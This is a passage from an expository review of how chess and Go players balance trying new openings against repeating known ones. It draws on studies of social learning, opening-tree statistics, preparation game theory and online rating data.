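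The two studies differ less than they seem. Anvari and colleagues measured what people did, such as how often they switched machines. Witte and colleagues also found that switching was fairly reliable, at 0.56 to 0.69, but that the strategies they inferred from people's choices were less reliable. How often a player switches openings might therefore be a stable habit, but a researcher couldn't infer it from how she plays slot machines.

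### From slot machines to experts

Most people in these experiments were novices at the task, and many were students. They started every game knowing almost nothing, and many tasks kept the earlier payouts on the screen. An expert starts with years of experience, has to remember most of it, and can also study a new option at home.

An expert chess player also has far more options than people in these experiments. Shimomura and Morita cite a finding that people explored less, both deliberately and at random, when a task offered a larger environment. Abir and colleagues cite studies in which people explored less under time pressure, which a chess clock also creates. These results suggest that experts might explore less in serious games than people do in the laboratory. But a player with twenty years of games ahead has a much longer horizon than six choices, which could encourage exploration,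 although people in Warren and colleagues' experiment explored no more with a horizon of eleven choices than with six.

The general patterns in these experiments are more likely to carry over to chess than the percentages are. People respond to how many choices remain, and they use shortcuts when calculation is too hard. Both patterns could hold, but we would need game records to know whether they do and how strongly.

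The other tasks described here had no opponent, but Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats competed against computer programs that predicted their next choice from earlier ones. Against weak programs, the rats found winning patterns and kept to them. Against stronger programs, they gave up the patterns and chose at random to be unpredictable rather than to explore.

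## Copying other players and surprising opponents

A chess player can look up how openings turned out for other people and copy the lines that did well, instead of trying every opening herself. Researchers call this social learning, which means learning by watching or interacting with others. As an earlier example showed, it can be better to let someone else try a new defence first. But someone has to be willing to go first, and her opponents can look up the same games.

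### Why copying may not help the group

Copying can spread through a population without making anyone better off. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) imagined an animal called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps work out for themselves how to behave, which takes effort but always leads to the right behaviour for current conditions. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, whose behaviour may be out of date.

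Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1 and the effort of working it out takes away 0.5, so a snerdwump that learns for itself gains 0.5. Each generation has a 20 per cent chance of an upheaval, which makes old information no better than a guess, worth 0 on average. When copiers are rare, their information is one generation old and worth 0.8 on average. When half the population copies, the information is one generation old half the time, two generations old a quarter of the time, and so on, and is worth 0.67 on average. If a share p of the population copies and the chance of an upheaval is u, a copier gains (1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u)) on average.

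| Share who copy | Copier's gain | Individual learner's gain | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Copiers do better than individual learners until three quarters of the population copies, so natural selection increases their number up to that point. Everyone then gains 0.5, the same as before anyone copied. The population would be better off with fewer copiers, but then each individual learner would gain by switching to copying.

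Rogers listed the assumptions that might fail. His snerdwumps don't prefer to copy successful individuals, never improve on what they copy, and don't decide when to copy by judging how good their information is. Chess players can do all three. He also assumed that a behaviour works equally well however many others use it. He thought this more realistic for farming than for social life, and it is certainly unrealistic for chess openings.

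### A tournament of strategies

*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) reports a tournament that offered €10,000 for the best strategy for combining copying with individual learning. The 104 entries competed in a bandit problem with 100 options, whose payoffs changed at random times. In each round, a simulated individual could use an option it knew and collect the payoff, find out exactly what a random unknown option paid, or watch what someone else was using. Watching sometimes gave wrong information about the option or its payoff. Individuals with higher average payoffs had more offspring, which usually inherited their strategy.

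The strategy that won the tournament, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by watching others, although most theory had predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would win. Watching took as long as trying something new, and in the first stage it added nothing to an individual's stock of options 53 per cent of the time.

Copying won because the individuals being watched used the best option they knew. Most payoffs were small and a few were large. If the average option pays 1, the best of two random options pays 1.5 on average, and the best of five pays about 2.3. A watcher therefore sees better options than it would find at random. When Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation to remove this advantage, copying did badly. A version of discountmachine that learned only by trying options itself came last among the finalists.

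Successful strategies also spent little time learning, and did most of it just after payoffs had fallen. The top two gave less weight to older information. For example, suppose an option's payoff was 10 when an individual last checked, the average payoff across options is 2, and each payoff has a 10 per cent chance of changing in any round. These strategies would estimate the option's payoff at 6.7 after five rounds and about 3.0 after twenty.

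The winning strategies depended on others to find new options. When Rendell and colleagues filled a population with a single strategy, strategies that had ranked high in the tournament tended to earn less than those that had ranked low. A population of pure copiers could find new options only through copying errors, and its payoffs fell when the researchers removed those errors. This supports Rogers's point that a strategy can beat its rivals and still leave the population worse off.

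Published chess games give copiers a similar advantage, because masters usually play lines they believe in. But the tournament had no opponents, so an option didn't lose value when everyone knew about it.

### How people copy

*Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (2015) notes that several research groups found people copying less than would have earned them the most. In a 100-question online quiz described in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (2020), 68 of the 225 participants never copied and only 19 copied on more than half of the questions. When participants could see how successful others were or how often others had been copied, those who copied more scored higher.

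Evidence on whether people explore less in groups is mixed. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) reviews experiments in which people in groups did less deliberate and less random exploration, although the group did better. In another experiment, people explored more after watching partners who explored a lot. Morishita and Suzuki's own participants preferred to learn from partners who explored less, even though partners who explore more reveal more information. Participants who mainly copied their partner's choices preferred partners who explored less, while those who learned from their partner's rewards preferred partners who explored more.

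Researchers have documented at least 26 social learning strategies, according to *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025). The studies of board games mainly test for four. Suppose that 70 per cent of last year's games from some position continued with move A and 30 per cent with move B. A player who copies a random game will play A 70 per cent of the time. Researchers look for departures from that figure:

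- Conformity means choosing the popular move more often than its share, so she plays A more than 70 per cent of the time.
- Anti-conformity means choosing it less often than its share, although she may still play A more often than B.
- Copying by success means favouring the move that has won more often.
- Copying by prestige means favouring the move that admired players choose or recommend.

A respected player's opinion can influence others more than a move's results do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an eighth move in Go that was gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional games. Professionals may have been right to listen, since a great player can see a flaw before it shows up in results.

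Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014), in *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior*, studied Black's first move in 31,137 professional Go games. The Japanese player Takemiya Masaki began opening on the 4-4 point, near a corner, in 1968 and did well with it. By 1977 Black was playing there in 78 per cent of games. Meanwhile White players found better replies, and the move then became less common for a time.

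Beheim and colleagues estimated that an average player chose this opening 53 per cent of the time when half of recent games had begun with it. That rose to 59 per cent when 60 per cent of recent games had begun with it, and to 61 per cent if the opening had also won ten percentage points more often than its main alternative. A player's own recent habits mattered about as much as everyone else's. Players aged 14 to 18 followed the trend most closely, while Takemiya hardly followed it at all. The estimates are consistent with copying, but players could also have changed together because many had read the same new analysis.

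### Copying in master chess

Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, looked for the same patterns in 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019 by players rated 2000 or above. Their baseline assumes that a player who reaches a position copies the move from a random game that reached it the previous year, so each move's share changes only by chance. They then let the probability of a move also depend on its share, its win rate, its win rate among the 50 highest-rated players, and how often those 50 played it. They fitted this model to three positions, using games from 1980 onwards.

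| Position | Games | Move studied | Pattern found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen's Pawn opening, Black's first move | 1,083,146 | Pawn to d5 or knight to f6 | Anti-conformity |
| Caro–Kann Defence, White's third move | 80,890 | Exchanging pawns on d5 | Copying by success |
| Najdorf Sicilian, White's sixth move | 82,557 | Pawn to h3 | Copying by prestige |

In the Queen's Pawn opening, Black's two main replies each tended to become more popular when they were rare and less popular when they were common. The effect was small. The chance of choosing the pawn move differed from its previous share by at most about 1.9 percentage points. These are the two most ordinary replies, unlike the outlandish moves that a Stanford press release, *How master chess players choose their opening gambits* (MacCormick, 2023), describes players choosing to rattle opponents. Players may avoid the popular reply because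 opponents have prepared for it. Stable tastes could also explain the pattern, because a share that varies around a fixed level tends to fall after a high year and rise after a low one.

In the Caro–Kann, White players exchanged pawns less and less often, and in the model this decline was associated with the move's poor results. Engines also rate advancing the pawn to e5 more highly, so some players may have switched because of computer analysis.

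In the Najdorf, the pawn move to h3 became popular quickly, and Lappo and colleagues linked its rise to its win rate among the top 50 players. They call this prestige bias, though it could equally be called copying the success of prestigious players. They also point out that a player might see the move in a top game and adopt it after checking it with an engine. Their model can't distinguish this player from one who simply copies.

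The shares varied more from year to year than the baseline predicts. Lappo and colleagues interpret this as players following only part of the record, equivalent to about 22 per cent of the games in the Queen's Pawn position, 30 per cent in the Caro–Kann and 45 per cent in the Najdorf. Specialists in a narrow line can keep up with more of its games. However, the model doesn't track individuals, so it can't distinguish players who repeat their own moves from those who copy someone else's. It also leaves out the first appearance of new moves.

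Chess players shifted away from popular moves, whereas Go players shifted towards them. Lappo and colleagues suggest that chess engines, which elite players have used since the late 1990s, let opponents quickly find the answer to any popular line. Go had no comparably strong programs until much later.

### When the opponent prepares

Suppose White can choose between a main line and a sideline, which departs from the moves that players consider best. Black has time to prepare for only one of them. White's expected scores are:

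| White plays | Black prepared for it | Black did not |
|---|---|---|
| Main line | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sideline | 0.45 | 0.65 |

If White always plays the same line, Black will prepare for it, and she will score 0.50 with the main line or 0.45 with the sideline. She does better by playing the sideline at random one time in three. If Black prepares for the main line, she scores ⅔ × 0.50 + ⅓ × 0.65 = 0.55. If he prepares for the sideline, she scores ⅔ × 0.60 + ⅓ × 0.45 = 0.55. With any other mixture, Black could hold her below 0.55 by preparing for the right line.

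So White should sometimes play the line that is weaker against a prepared opponent, even if she has nothing to learn from it. Black should prepare for the sideline half of the time, although he will face it in only a third of games, because his preparation lowers White's score by 0.20 there and by only 0.10 in the main line.

The sideline can be much worse than this and still be useful. Even if a prepared opponent would beat it every time, White should play it in about 13 per cent of games, for an average score of 0.52. It becomes useless only if it scores no more than 0.50 against an unprepared opponent, because White can get that from the main line even when Black is prepared for it.

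Professional chess players seem to look for such lines. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a study of a chess program, strong players commented that the best moves are now so thoroughly analysed that new ones no longer surprise anyone. Preparation therefore focuses on slightly inferior moves that are hard to answer. Lappo and colleagues explain that these can work because some moves are weak only if the opponent finds the one good reply.

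A player who explores a new line does worse at first and may benefit later, but a surprising line helps her most in the first game she plays it.

### Preparation as a game of its own

*Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints* (Orton, 2021) treats preparation as a formal game. Before play, each side chooses positions for which to memorise a strong move. In those positions the player moves instantly from memory, and in all others she must think with the clock running. A player who memorises a position must also memorise her own moves leading to it, and each memorised move incurs a small penalty.

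Orton proved that the more predictable a player is, the fewer positions an opponent needs to memorise to do well against her. A strategy must therefore be partly random to hold up against this preparation. In ordinary game theory, by contrast, a chess player with unlimited computing power could play the same best move every time.

Orton tested this with the engine Stockfish, which had 10 milliseconds per move during play and 50 milliseconds for each prepared move. Preparation worked best against a predictable opponent. Extra randomness helped the opponent until the harm from playing weaker moves outweighed the benefit. At that point, an opponent choosing between two moves that differed in value by one pawn would play the worse one about 27 per cent of the time.

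These numbers don't apply directly to people, because the experiment deducted only 0.01 points for memorising a thousand positions, a far smaller penalty than the time and effort it would take a person. According to the theory, players need less randomness when it is harder for their opponents to memorise lines.

### Four causes of a new move

A player may choose a new move to learn how good it is or to surprise her opponent. She may also choose it because she misjudged the position, or because she doesn't know the usual line and is working out her own moves. The table lists the evidence we should expect from each of these four causes. It leaves out new moves that she had already judged best while preparing at home, which count as exploitation.

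| Cause | Time she spends on the move | Engine's opinion | Her later games |
|---|---|---|---|
| To learn | Short or long | Unclear or slightly worse | Plays it again if it does well |
| To surprise | Short, if she prepared it | Often slightly worse, but hard to answer | Plays it less once opponents know it, even if she won |
| Mistake | Short or long | Clearly worse | Avoids it |
| Ignorance of the usual line | Often long, early in the game | Good or bad | May switch to the usual line |

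*A method for comparing chess openings* (2014) used engine games to test ten opening innovations and found that five weakened the innovator's position. These results alone don't show whether each of the five was a mistake or a deliberate gamble that the opponent wouldn't find the right reply.

A player's own record can help rule out ignorance of the usual move. If she has played that move from the same position twenty times and then plays a different one, she probably knows the line, although she may have forgotten part of it. Weaker players have shorter records in any one line, so this check works best for professionals.

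The timing of new moves can help show whether a player is trying to learn or to surprise her opponents. A player who wants to learn should try fewer new moves as a match nears its end, while one who wants to surprise has no reason to cut back and may even save her best surprise for the last game. A player who wants to surprise should also vary her moves more when opponents have weeks to prepare for her than when they learn of the pairing the night before. Neither test is perfect. For example, a player who is behind near the end may take risks regardless of what she hopes to learn.

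Researchers could also ask the players, but a professional who expects to meet the same opponents again has good reason not to explain her preparation truthfully.

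## How often chess players leave known lines

It is fairly easy to count how often chess players make new moves, but hard to tell from a game record why they make them. Perotti and colleagues counted new moves in detail to understand how people with bounded rationality divide their choices between new possibilities and old ones. They used the tree described in the first section, which they built from about 1.4 million games, and counted each new branch as an innovation.

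Most of the players were strong. Schaigorodsky, Perotti and Billoni (2013) studied the same collection in *Memory and long-range correlations in chess games* and found an average rating of about 2300, roughly master level.

### The chance of a new branch

When n earlier games have begun with the same moves, the player can next play a move that someone has already tried there or a new one. Perotti and colleagues found that the chance of a new move is close to n^(−0.88), or about 13 per cent after 10 games, 1.7 per cent after 100 and 0.2 per cent after 1,000.

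New moves keep appearing even at points that many games have reached, but less and less often. If the formula held exactly, games 101 to 1,000 would add between four and five new moves, and games 1,001 to 10,000 would add six.

### How fast the lines multiply

Perotti and colleagues also counted how many different lines the games followed at each depth. Depth counts half-moves (single moves by one player), so a line of depth 4 has two moves by each side. At first almost every game adds a new line. Later, more games repeat old lines, and the number of lines grows as the number of games raised to a power below 1. At depth d, that power is about 1 − 0.85^d.

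| Depth in half-moves | Power | Growth in lines when games increase tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 0.48 | 3.0 times |
| 9 | 0.77 | 5.9 times |
| 16 | 0.93 | 8.4 times |

Players are willing to try only a limited number of lines early in the game. The rules allow 197,281 sequences of four half-moves, but Schaigorodsky, Perotti and Billoni (2015), in *A study of memory effects in a chess database*, counted only 6,279 in these games. The most popular sequence, in which both sides advance the king's pawn two squares and then develop a knight, accounted for 7.8 per cent of games. By 16 half-moves, however, the number of lines grows almost in proportion to the number of games.

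The number of different words in a collection of texts grows in the same way, more slowly than the total length, a pattern called Heaps' law. The power is usually between 0.4 and 0.6, according to *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026), which applies the law to recipes. The power for chess lines of depth 4 is in that range.

The formula for lines follows roughly from the falling chance of a new branch. Suppose the chance of a new move at a point falls as n^(−0.85), where n is the number of games that reach it. This is close to the measured n^(−0.88), and it means the number of different moves tried there grows as n^0.15. If the games split evenly among those moves, each move gets about n^0.85 games. Those games split again in the same way, so after d half-moves the average line has n^(0.85^d) games. The number of lines is the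 total number of games divided by this average, so it grows as the total to the power 1 − 0.85^d. Real games split very unevenly, so this is only an approximation.

### Why a few openings are so popular

Blasius and Tönjes (2007), in *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, had already studied a finished tree of about 1.4 million games, counting how many games followed each line up to a depth of 40 half-moves. The number of lines that more than n games followed was roughly proportional to 1/n, so about a tenth as many lines had more than 1,000 games as had more than 100. This is a form of Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Zipf, who found a similar pattern in word frequencies. It held from the rarest lines to the most common, over six orders of magnitude.

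Such a pattern can arise if, for example, players in a million games always split evenly among ten moves. After one half-move there are 10 lines with 100,000 games each, after two there are 100 lines with 10,000 each, and after three there are 1,000 lines with 1,000 each. Lines with a tenth as many games are therefore ten times as numerous. Blasius and Tönjes showed that Zipf's law follows from almost any way of splitting, as long as it is the same throughout the tree.

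Games are spread more evenly across lines as play goes on. At depth 12, the most popular 23 per cent of lines contained 80 per cent of the games. Beyond about depth 15, rarely played lines together contained most of the games. Blasius and Tönjes explained that repeated splitting of lines produces this change even if players behave the same way throughout, so the change does not show that players start to experiment at this point.

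We can learn little from Zipf's law about how people choose. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found it in games between programs trained without human games, and something close to it in games of random legal moves. They counted board positions rather than sequences of moves. Xu, Li and Zhou (2015), in *Weiqi games as a tree*, found the law in 57,090 professional Go games.

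### Do popular moves attract more players?

Blasius and Tönjes measured what share of the games that reached a given point continued with the same move. If that share is r, the density of choices at r is 2/(π√(1 − r²)), which rises steeply as r approaches 1. According to this formula, 29 per cent of choices go to a move played in more than nine tenths of the games that reached that point, and two thirds go to a move played in more than half of them.

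Perotti and colleagues found the same curve while the tree was growing, but the two groups interpreted it in opposite ways. Blasius and Tönjes had in mind a standard model of preferential growth, in which each player either makes a new move or copies a random earlier game. That model predicts a curve that falls as the share rises, so they concluded that chess openings don't grow this way. Perotti and colleagues used the term more broadly. They found that the more games had followed a known continuation, the more often later games followed it, and they counted this as an unusual kind of preferential growth.

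This dispute is partly about words, and neither reading shows that players copy one another. Suppose 70 per cent of players would choose a certain move after thinking for themselves. The move would then appear in about 70 per cent of both past and future games, even if no player had ever seen anyone else's games.

In *Power laws in chess*, the physicist Sergei Maslov proposed that the curve reflects skill. He argued that most positions have only one best move, so strong players tend to agree on it, while players with no skill would produce a flatter curve. He suggested comparing the best players with the worst.

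*Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (Chacoma and Billoni, 2024) compared 3,000 games from world and European championships, 1,000 Lichess games with an average rating above 2500, and 3,000 Lichess games with an average rating below 1500. The popularity of lines followed Zipf's law at every level. But as Maslov expected, stronger players agreed on a single move more often, and weaker players spread out over more lines. Strong players also memorise more opening theory, so their agreement may not come from skill in judging positions. The samples were also small, so few lines beyond the opening would have had enough games to compare.

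### A model that grows its own tree

Perotti and colleagues then tried to reproduce their findings with a simulation. Each simulated game starts at the root of the tree. At a point that n games have reached, it starts a new branch with probability n^(−ν), where the researchers set ν. Otherwise it follows an existing branch. In one version, the chance of following a branch is proportional to the number of games that have already taken it. In another, it depends on the curve measured in real games. The researchers generated a hundred trees of a million games each.

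The modeled growth in the number of lines matched the data well, with a base of 0.846 instead of 0.85 in the proportional version. However, that version needed a ν of 0.85 and the version using the measured curve needed 0.95, while the real value was 0.88.

The simulation was less accurate about when growth slows down. According to the researchers' fits, almost every real game adds a new line at depth 16 until there are roughly 1,400 games, compared with roughly 11,000 in the proportional version. Perotti and colleagues considered the match good because growth slows later at greater depths in both the real games and the simulation, but the difference in timing is large.

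When the simulation chose among existing branches without regard to popularity, the results were far from the data. A successful model therefore needs games to concentrate on some moves, though it need not assume that popularity itself attracts players. Several other changes to the model made little difference, so the model is robust, but the data don't show which version is right.

### Openings go in and out of fashion

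In the model, only the number of earlier games matters, so a branch that 1,000 games took last month is no more attractive than one that 1,000 games took ten years ago. Real openings go in and out of fashion, and Schaigorodsky and colleagues tested for this by turning the record into a series of numbers, such as the popularity of each game's first four half-moves. They then measured how far the running total of the series drifted from its average. A value of 0.5 means that earlier games don't help predict later ones, and a higher value means that similar openings come in long runs.

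Games scored about 0.75 on popularity in their original order and about 0.5 in random order. Players rated above 2400 showed the strongest memory over the longest periods. The original order is approximate, because the record contains about 380 games a day and doesn't give their order within each day.

In their later study, Schaigorodsky and colleagues used a model by Cattuto and others in which people are less likely to copy older games. With the values that best fit the record, a game from a day earlier is about a fifth as likely to be copied as the latest one. The model reproduced the popularity of lines and the long runs. But it treats a sequence of four half-moves as a single item, so it cannot describe how the tree grows.

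A change in fashion can look like either exploration or exploitation. If players return to an opening that was popular thirty years ago, they are trying something unfamiliar to most of their opponents, but the tree may already contain it.

### What the count includes

Perotti and colleagues wrote that a novelty becomes an innovation only when it brings some benefit, but their count includes every new branch, good or bad. For example, a player who leaves her queen where it can be taken on the sixth move adds a branch if nobody has made that mistake before. Chess players usually expect a novelty to have some theoretical value, according to the Lichess post *Opening novelty rates of the 2024 Candidates*, although its author found this hard to define. Any of the four causes described in the previous section can produce a new branch, and the count does not distinguish between them.

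The count also includes old positions that players reach through a new order of moves. For example, White can advance the queen's pawn, wait for Black to bring out the king's knight, and then advance the pawn in front of the queen's bishop, or make the two pawn moves in the opposite order and reach the same position. Barthelemy and de Domenico (2026), in *Slow structures, fast degrees of freedom, and the morphology of chess openings*, found that 682 sequences of ten half-moves in a catalogue of named openings led to only 619 positions. If a similar share applies to real games, about one new sequence in eleven at that depth would lead to a position that another sequence also reaches.

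The tree starts empty in 1998. Perotti and colleagues tested the effect of this late start on games simulated with their own model, in which players always follow the same rule. Real play has changed, however. *Move-by-move dynamics of the advantage in chess matches reveals population-level learning* (2012) reports that the opening stage has been getting longer, approaching 15.6 moves on a time scale of 130 years. A late start could therefore matter more in the real record than in the simulation.

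In *The Agadmator Index*, an enthusiast's count of 4.55 million games since 1800, 96.4 per cent of games reached a position that no earlier game in the collection had reached. The share was 93.9 per cent in the 1990s and 98.9 per cent in the early 2020s, although there were more old positions to repeat. The collection has some duplicate games and missing dates, but these can't explain why nearly every game is new. There are so many possible games that two players who simply keep playing will almost always leave the record, even if they have no wish to explore. A larger collection would not make the total number of innovations more meaningful, so it is more useful to ask when players leave the record and what they give up by doing so.

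### A crowd is not a player

The falling chance of a new branch does not by itself show that individual players follow the upper confidence bound rule, under which a person tries unfamiliar options less often as she learns more about the familiar ones. The tree counts games played by the whole population, and an individual player may have seen only a few of them. She may also have played a move many times before it first appeared in the record.

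The curve can arise even when nobody explores or learns. Suppose that players never look at earlier games or change their minds, and that half of those who reach a given position prefer one move, a quarter another, an eighth a third, and so on through the legal moves. The record still fills up with the common moves first, so the chance that the next game brings a new move keeps falling.

| Earlier games | Chance of a new move, fitted to real games | Chance with fixed preferences |
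|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 13% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 0.14% |

These preferences are invented, and they fit less well as the number of games grows. But they come close enough to show that researchers can't conclude from the curve alone that people explore less when they know more. They would have to follow the same players over time to find out.

Schaigorodsky and colleagues looked at the most active player in the collection, who had 1,377 games. The number of different lines of depth 4 in those games was 9 per cent of the number of games, compared with 0.5 per cent for the whole collection. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the percentage falls as a record grows. If the number of lines grows as the number of games to the power of 0.48, the collection's 6,279 lines imply about 230 lines, or 17 per cent, in a typical set of 1,377 games. So this player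 probably repeated lines more than the population did, although opponents chose half of the moves.

Schaigorodsky and colleagues found that every player with a long record returned to favourite lines in bursts, playing a line often for a while and then dropping it. The bursts disappeared when they combined all the players' records.

The population's record also doesn't show which positions were new to the person playing. According to *When does a Lichess player experience a new move on average?*, a count based on 207 slow online games, players reached a position that was new in their own records after an average of 5.7 moves by each side. Many of those positions would appear in a database of master games.

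### Does the pattern show that chess has no winning strategy?

Perotti and colleagues concluded that "in chess there is no winning strategy" and that players can always find something new, because in their formula the chance of a new branch never falls to zero, however many games have reached a given point. They seem to assume that if one side could force a win, players would eventually settle on the winning moves and stop trying others.

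But whether a winning strategy exists depends only on the rules. As the first section explained, either White can force a win, Black can, or both can force at least a draw. If neither side has a winning strategy, chess is a draw with perfect play. It may well be one, but people who cannot calculate the answer will keep trying new moves in all three cases. The record can show at most that players have not found and adopted a winning strategy.

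Mathematicians have proved that the player who goes first in Connect Four can force a win. Yet in Neumann and Gros's simulations, Connect Four games followed Zipf's law, as chess openings do. Neumann and Gros didn't measure the chance of a new branch, but players who choose at random will keep trying new moves despite the forced win.

Players who know how to win have no reason to settle on one move if several moves win. In the endgames that Salant and Spenkuch studied, on average about three quarters of the legal moves kept the win, so players could vary their choices without giving it up. The losing side has good reason to try something different, since its usual moves lose.

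The formula also can't hold at every point in the tree. For the starting position, it implies that players would have tried almost 40 different first moves in 1.4 million games, but White has only 20 legal ones.

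## How a player's skill changes the mix of old and new

The opening tree in the previous section combines games by players of all levels, so it cannot show whether people try new moves more or less often as they get stronger. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) compared players at four skill levels by finding where their games first left opening theory.

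The study used 76,562 chess games from 2008 between players rated 1600 to 2399, from average players to masters. Its record of theory was the opening tree in the chess program Fritz 12, which contains the important moves that people have played or analysed. For each game, the study recorded which player first made a move outside this tree and how many half-moves of theory came before it.

| Level | Rating | Average half-moves of theory | Estimated moves memorised |
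|---|---|---|---|
| Class B | 1600–1799 | 14.3 | 10,930 |
| Class A | 1800–1999 | 15.6 | 32,800 |
| Candidate master | 2000–2199 | 16.7 | 59,044 |
| Master | 2200–2399 | 18.0 | 98,410 |

Players rated 200 points higher follow opening theory for about 1.3 more half-moves on average, which is less than one move by each side. Individual games vary far more, with a standard deviation of about 7 half-moves among masters. Many masters' games therefore leave theory earlier than the average class B game.

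A player may leave opening theory because she doesn't know the next move or because she has a new idea. Chassy and Gobet think ignorance is the more common reason, especially among weaker players, but they could not always tell the two apart. They assumed that whoever left first knew the line up to that point and no further, which underestimates the knowledge of a master who leaves early on purpose.

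The assumption may overrate other players, who can find theoretical moves by good general judgement because a sensible move is often the theoretical one. Chassy and Gobet calculated that someone choosing at random among the moves a master might play would stay in theory for 18 half-moves only about 4 times in 100,000, but players don't choose at random.

### The cost of knowing more

The estimates of memorised moves assume that the opponent has three reasonable moves each turn and that the player prepares one answer to each. With White, she learns one first move, three replies to it, her answer to each reply, nine further replies, and so on, which comes to 39,364 moves over the first 18 half-moves. With Black, she learns another 59,046, for a total of 98,410.

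The total depends heavily on these assumptions. If the opponent has only two reasonable moves each time, it falls to 3,577. If the player also prepares two moves of her own in every position, it rises to more than a million. In each version, though, a little more depth requires much more memorising. By the estimates in the table, a candidate master must learn about 39,000 more moves to match a master, whose theory runs only about one half-move deeper.

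A player with a second repertoire, meaning another set of openings that she has studied and normally plays, is less predictable but has twice as much to memorise.

Chassy and Gobet cite an experiment by Bilalić and colleagues in which players handled positions from their own openings better than positions from other openings, by about 200 rating points. If that difference applied to whole games, a player in an unfamiliar opening would expect to score 0.24 instead of 0.50 against an equal opponent. The real loss is probably smaller, because the opponent may not know the opening either. Still, an expert has more to lose than a beginner by trying something new, as we would expect from March's argument about competence.

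### Memory and calculation

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether strong chess players win mainly because they know more or because they calculate further. Adriaan de Groot, who began the study of chess thinking in the 1940s, found hardly any difference in how deeply strong and weaker players searched. Later studies that included players weaker than his found that stronger players searched more, although grandmasters sometimes searched less than masters. Campitelli and Gobet suggested that experts rely on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and calculate at length when the position is complex.

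Chassy and Gobet argue that the role of memorised moves is underestimated. Opening theory made up 21 per cent of the average game in their sample, and they suggest that players put off serious thinking until their knowledge runs out. They describe opening knowledge as search that other people have already done, so a player who follows theory is exploiting what others explored.

However, their data show only that stronger players stay in theory longer. They may also study more of everything else. A difference of under four half-moves between the lowest and highest groups seems too small to explain a gap of 570 rating points by itself.

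### Favourite openings

In *Quantifying human performance in chess*, Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston studied repetition directly, using 123 million fast games, mostly with three or five minutes per player, that nearly a million people played on Lichess between 2013 and 2016. They divided the players into four equal groups by rating and called the top group experts, who are strong online players but not necessarily masters.

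They measured variety with Shannon entropy. A player who always makes the same choice has an entropy of 0. If she splits her games evenly between two choices, it is 1, and if she splits them evenly among four, it is 2. If she makes one choice 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, it is 0.47.

Beginners varied their first move with White more than experts did. They also played their favourite opening about as often as their second favourite, while experts clearly preferred one. People who had played at least 3,000 games showed less variety in their third thousand than in their first.

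Experts' choices of openings had lower entropy than beginners' choices, but experts switched openings between consecutive games more often. Both can be true because entropy doesn't depend on the order of the games. Someone who plays four openings for 25 games in a row each has an entropy of 2 bits but switches only three times in 100 games, while someone who alternates between two openings has an entropy of 1 bit and switches 99 times.

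Experts also met more variety than beginners once Chowdhary and colleagues counted the named variations within each opening. For example, the Sicilian Defence takes one move by each side, but its Najdorf variation takes five. Two players who abandon theory on the third move won't reach the Najdorf, so this count partly measures how much theory people know. The count may also favour experts because they play more games, and a short record tends to understate variety.

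Grandmasters play many different openings when these are divided into narrow categories. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a grandmaster's most frequent opening with a given colour usually accounts for only 2 to 5 per cent of games.

Many players scored worse with their favourite opening than with their second favourite, and this was more common among experts. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that these players could improve by changing their habits, but some may just have been unlucky. If a player's true chance of winning is 3 percentage points higher with her favourite, her second favourite still has about a one in three chance of showing the better record after 100 games with each, ignoring draws.

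*Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) compared opening replies in games between strength-limited copies of the chess engine Stockfish. The replies that scored best in a first round of games did no better in new games than letting the engine choose freely. A player who switches to whatever has scored best so far could likewise see no improvement.

### Do players who vary more improve faster?

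Schut, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, followed 1,873 Lichess players through hundreds or thousands of games each. Those who saw a greater variety of opening positions improved more. This can be true even if stronger players repeat themselves, though the two findings seem to conflict.

One study compares players of different strength, while the other examines which players improve. Suppose that among players rated 1500, those who vary their openings gain 100 points in a year and the rest gain 60, while at 2000 the gains are 30 and 20. If most players at 1500 vary their openings and most at 2000 don't, the stronger players will be more repetitive, even though those who vary improve faster at both levels.

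This pattern would arise if people try many options early and narrow down later, which makes sense when they have a long time to use what they learn. The players with 3,000 games did narrow down, and because Chowdhary and colleagues followed the same people throughout, the change cannot be due to adventurous players quitting. But people who play 3,000 games may differ from those who stop after 300, and a player may settle on an opening out of habit without having learned that it suits her.

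The studies also measured different things. Schut and colleagues counted the positions that players encountered. A player who always chooses the Sicilian can encounter many different positions if her opponents vary their replies.

Variety could also result from improvement. Lichess pairs people with opponents of similar strength, so a player who improves will meet stronger opponents. Chowdhary and colleagues found that stronger players face a wider range of replies when they play White, so her games may become more varied even if her own choices stay the same. Or ambition could cause both improvement and variety, if keen players study harder and enjoy trying new openings.

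The support for variety is weaker in *Practice Structure Predicts Skill Growth in Online Chess*, a study of 826 Lichess players by Meireles, Mendes-Neves and Mendes-Moreira. They found a modest link between fast learning and the entropy of pairs of moves. But the entropy feature in their model measures how steadily a player's variety rose or fell from month to month. Their score for fast learning also gives credit for a high starting rating. They suggest that players may alternate between periods of exploring and consolidating, but they did not test this.

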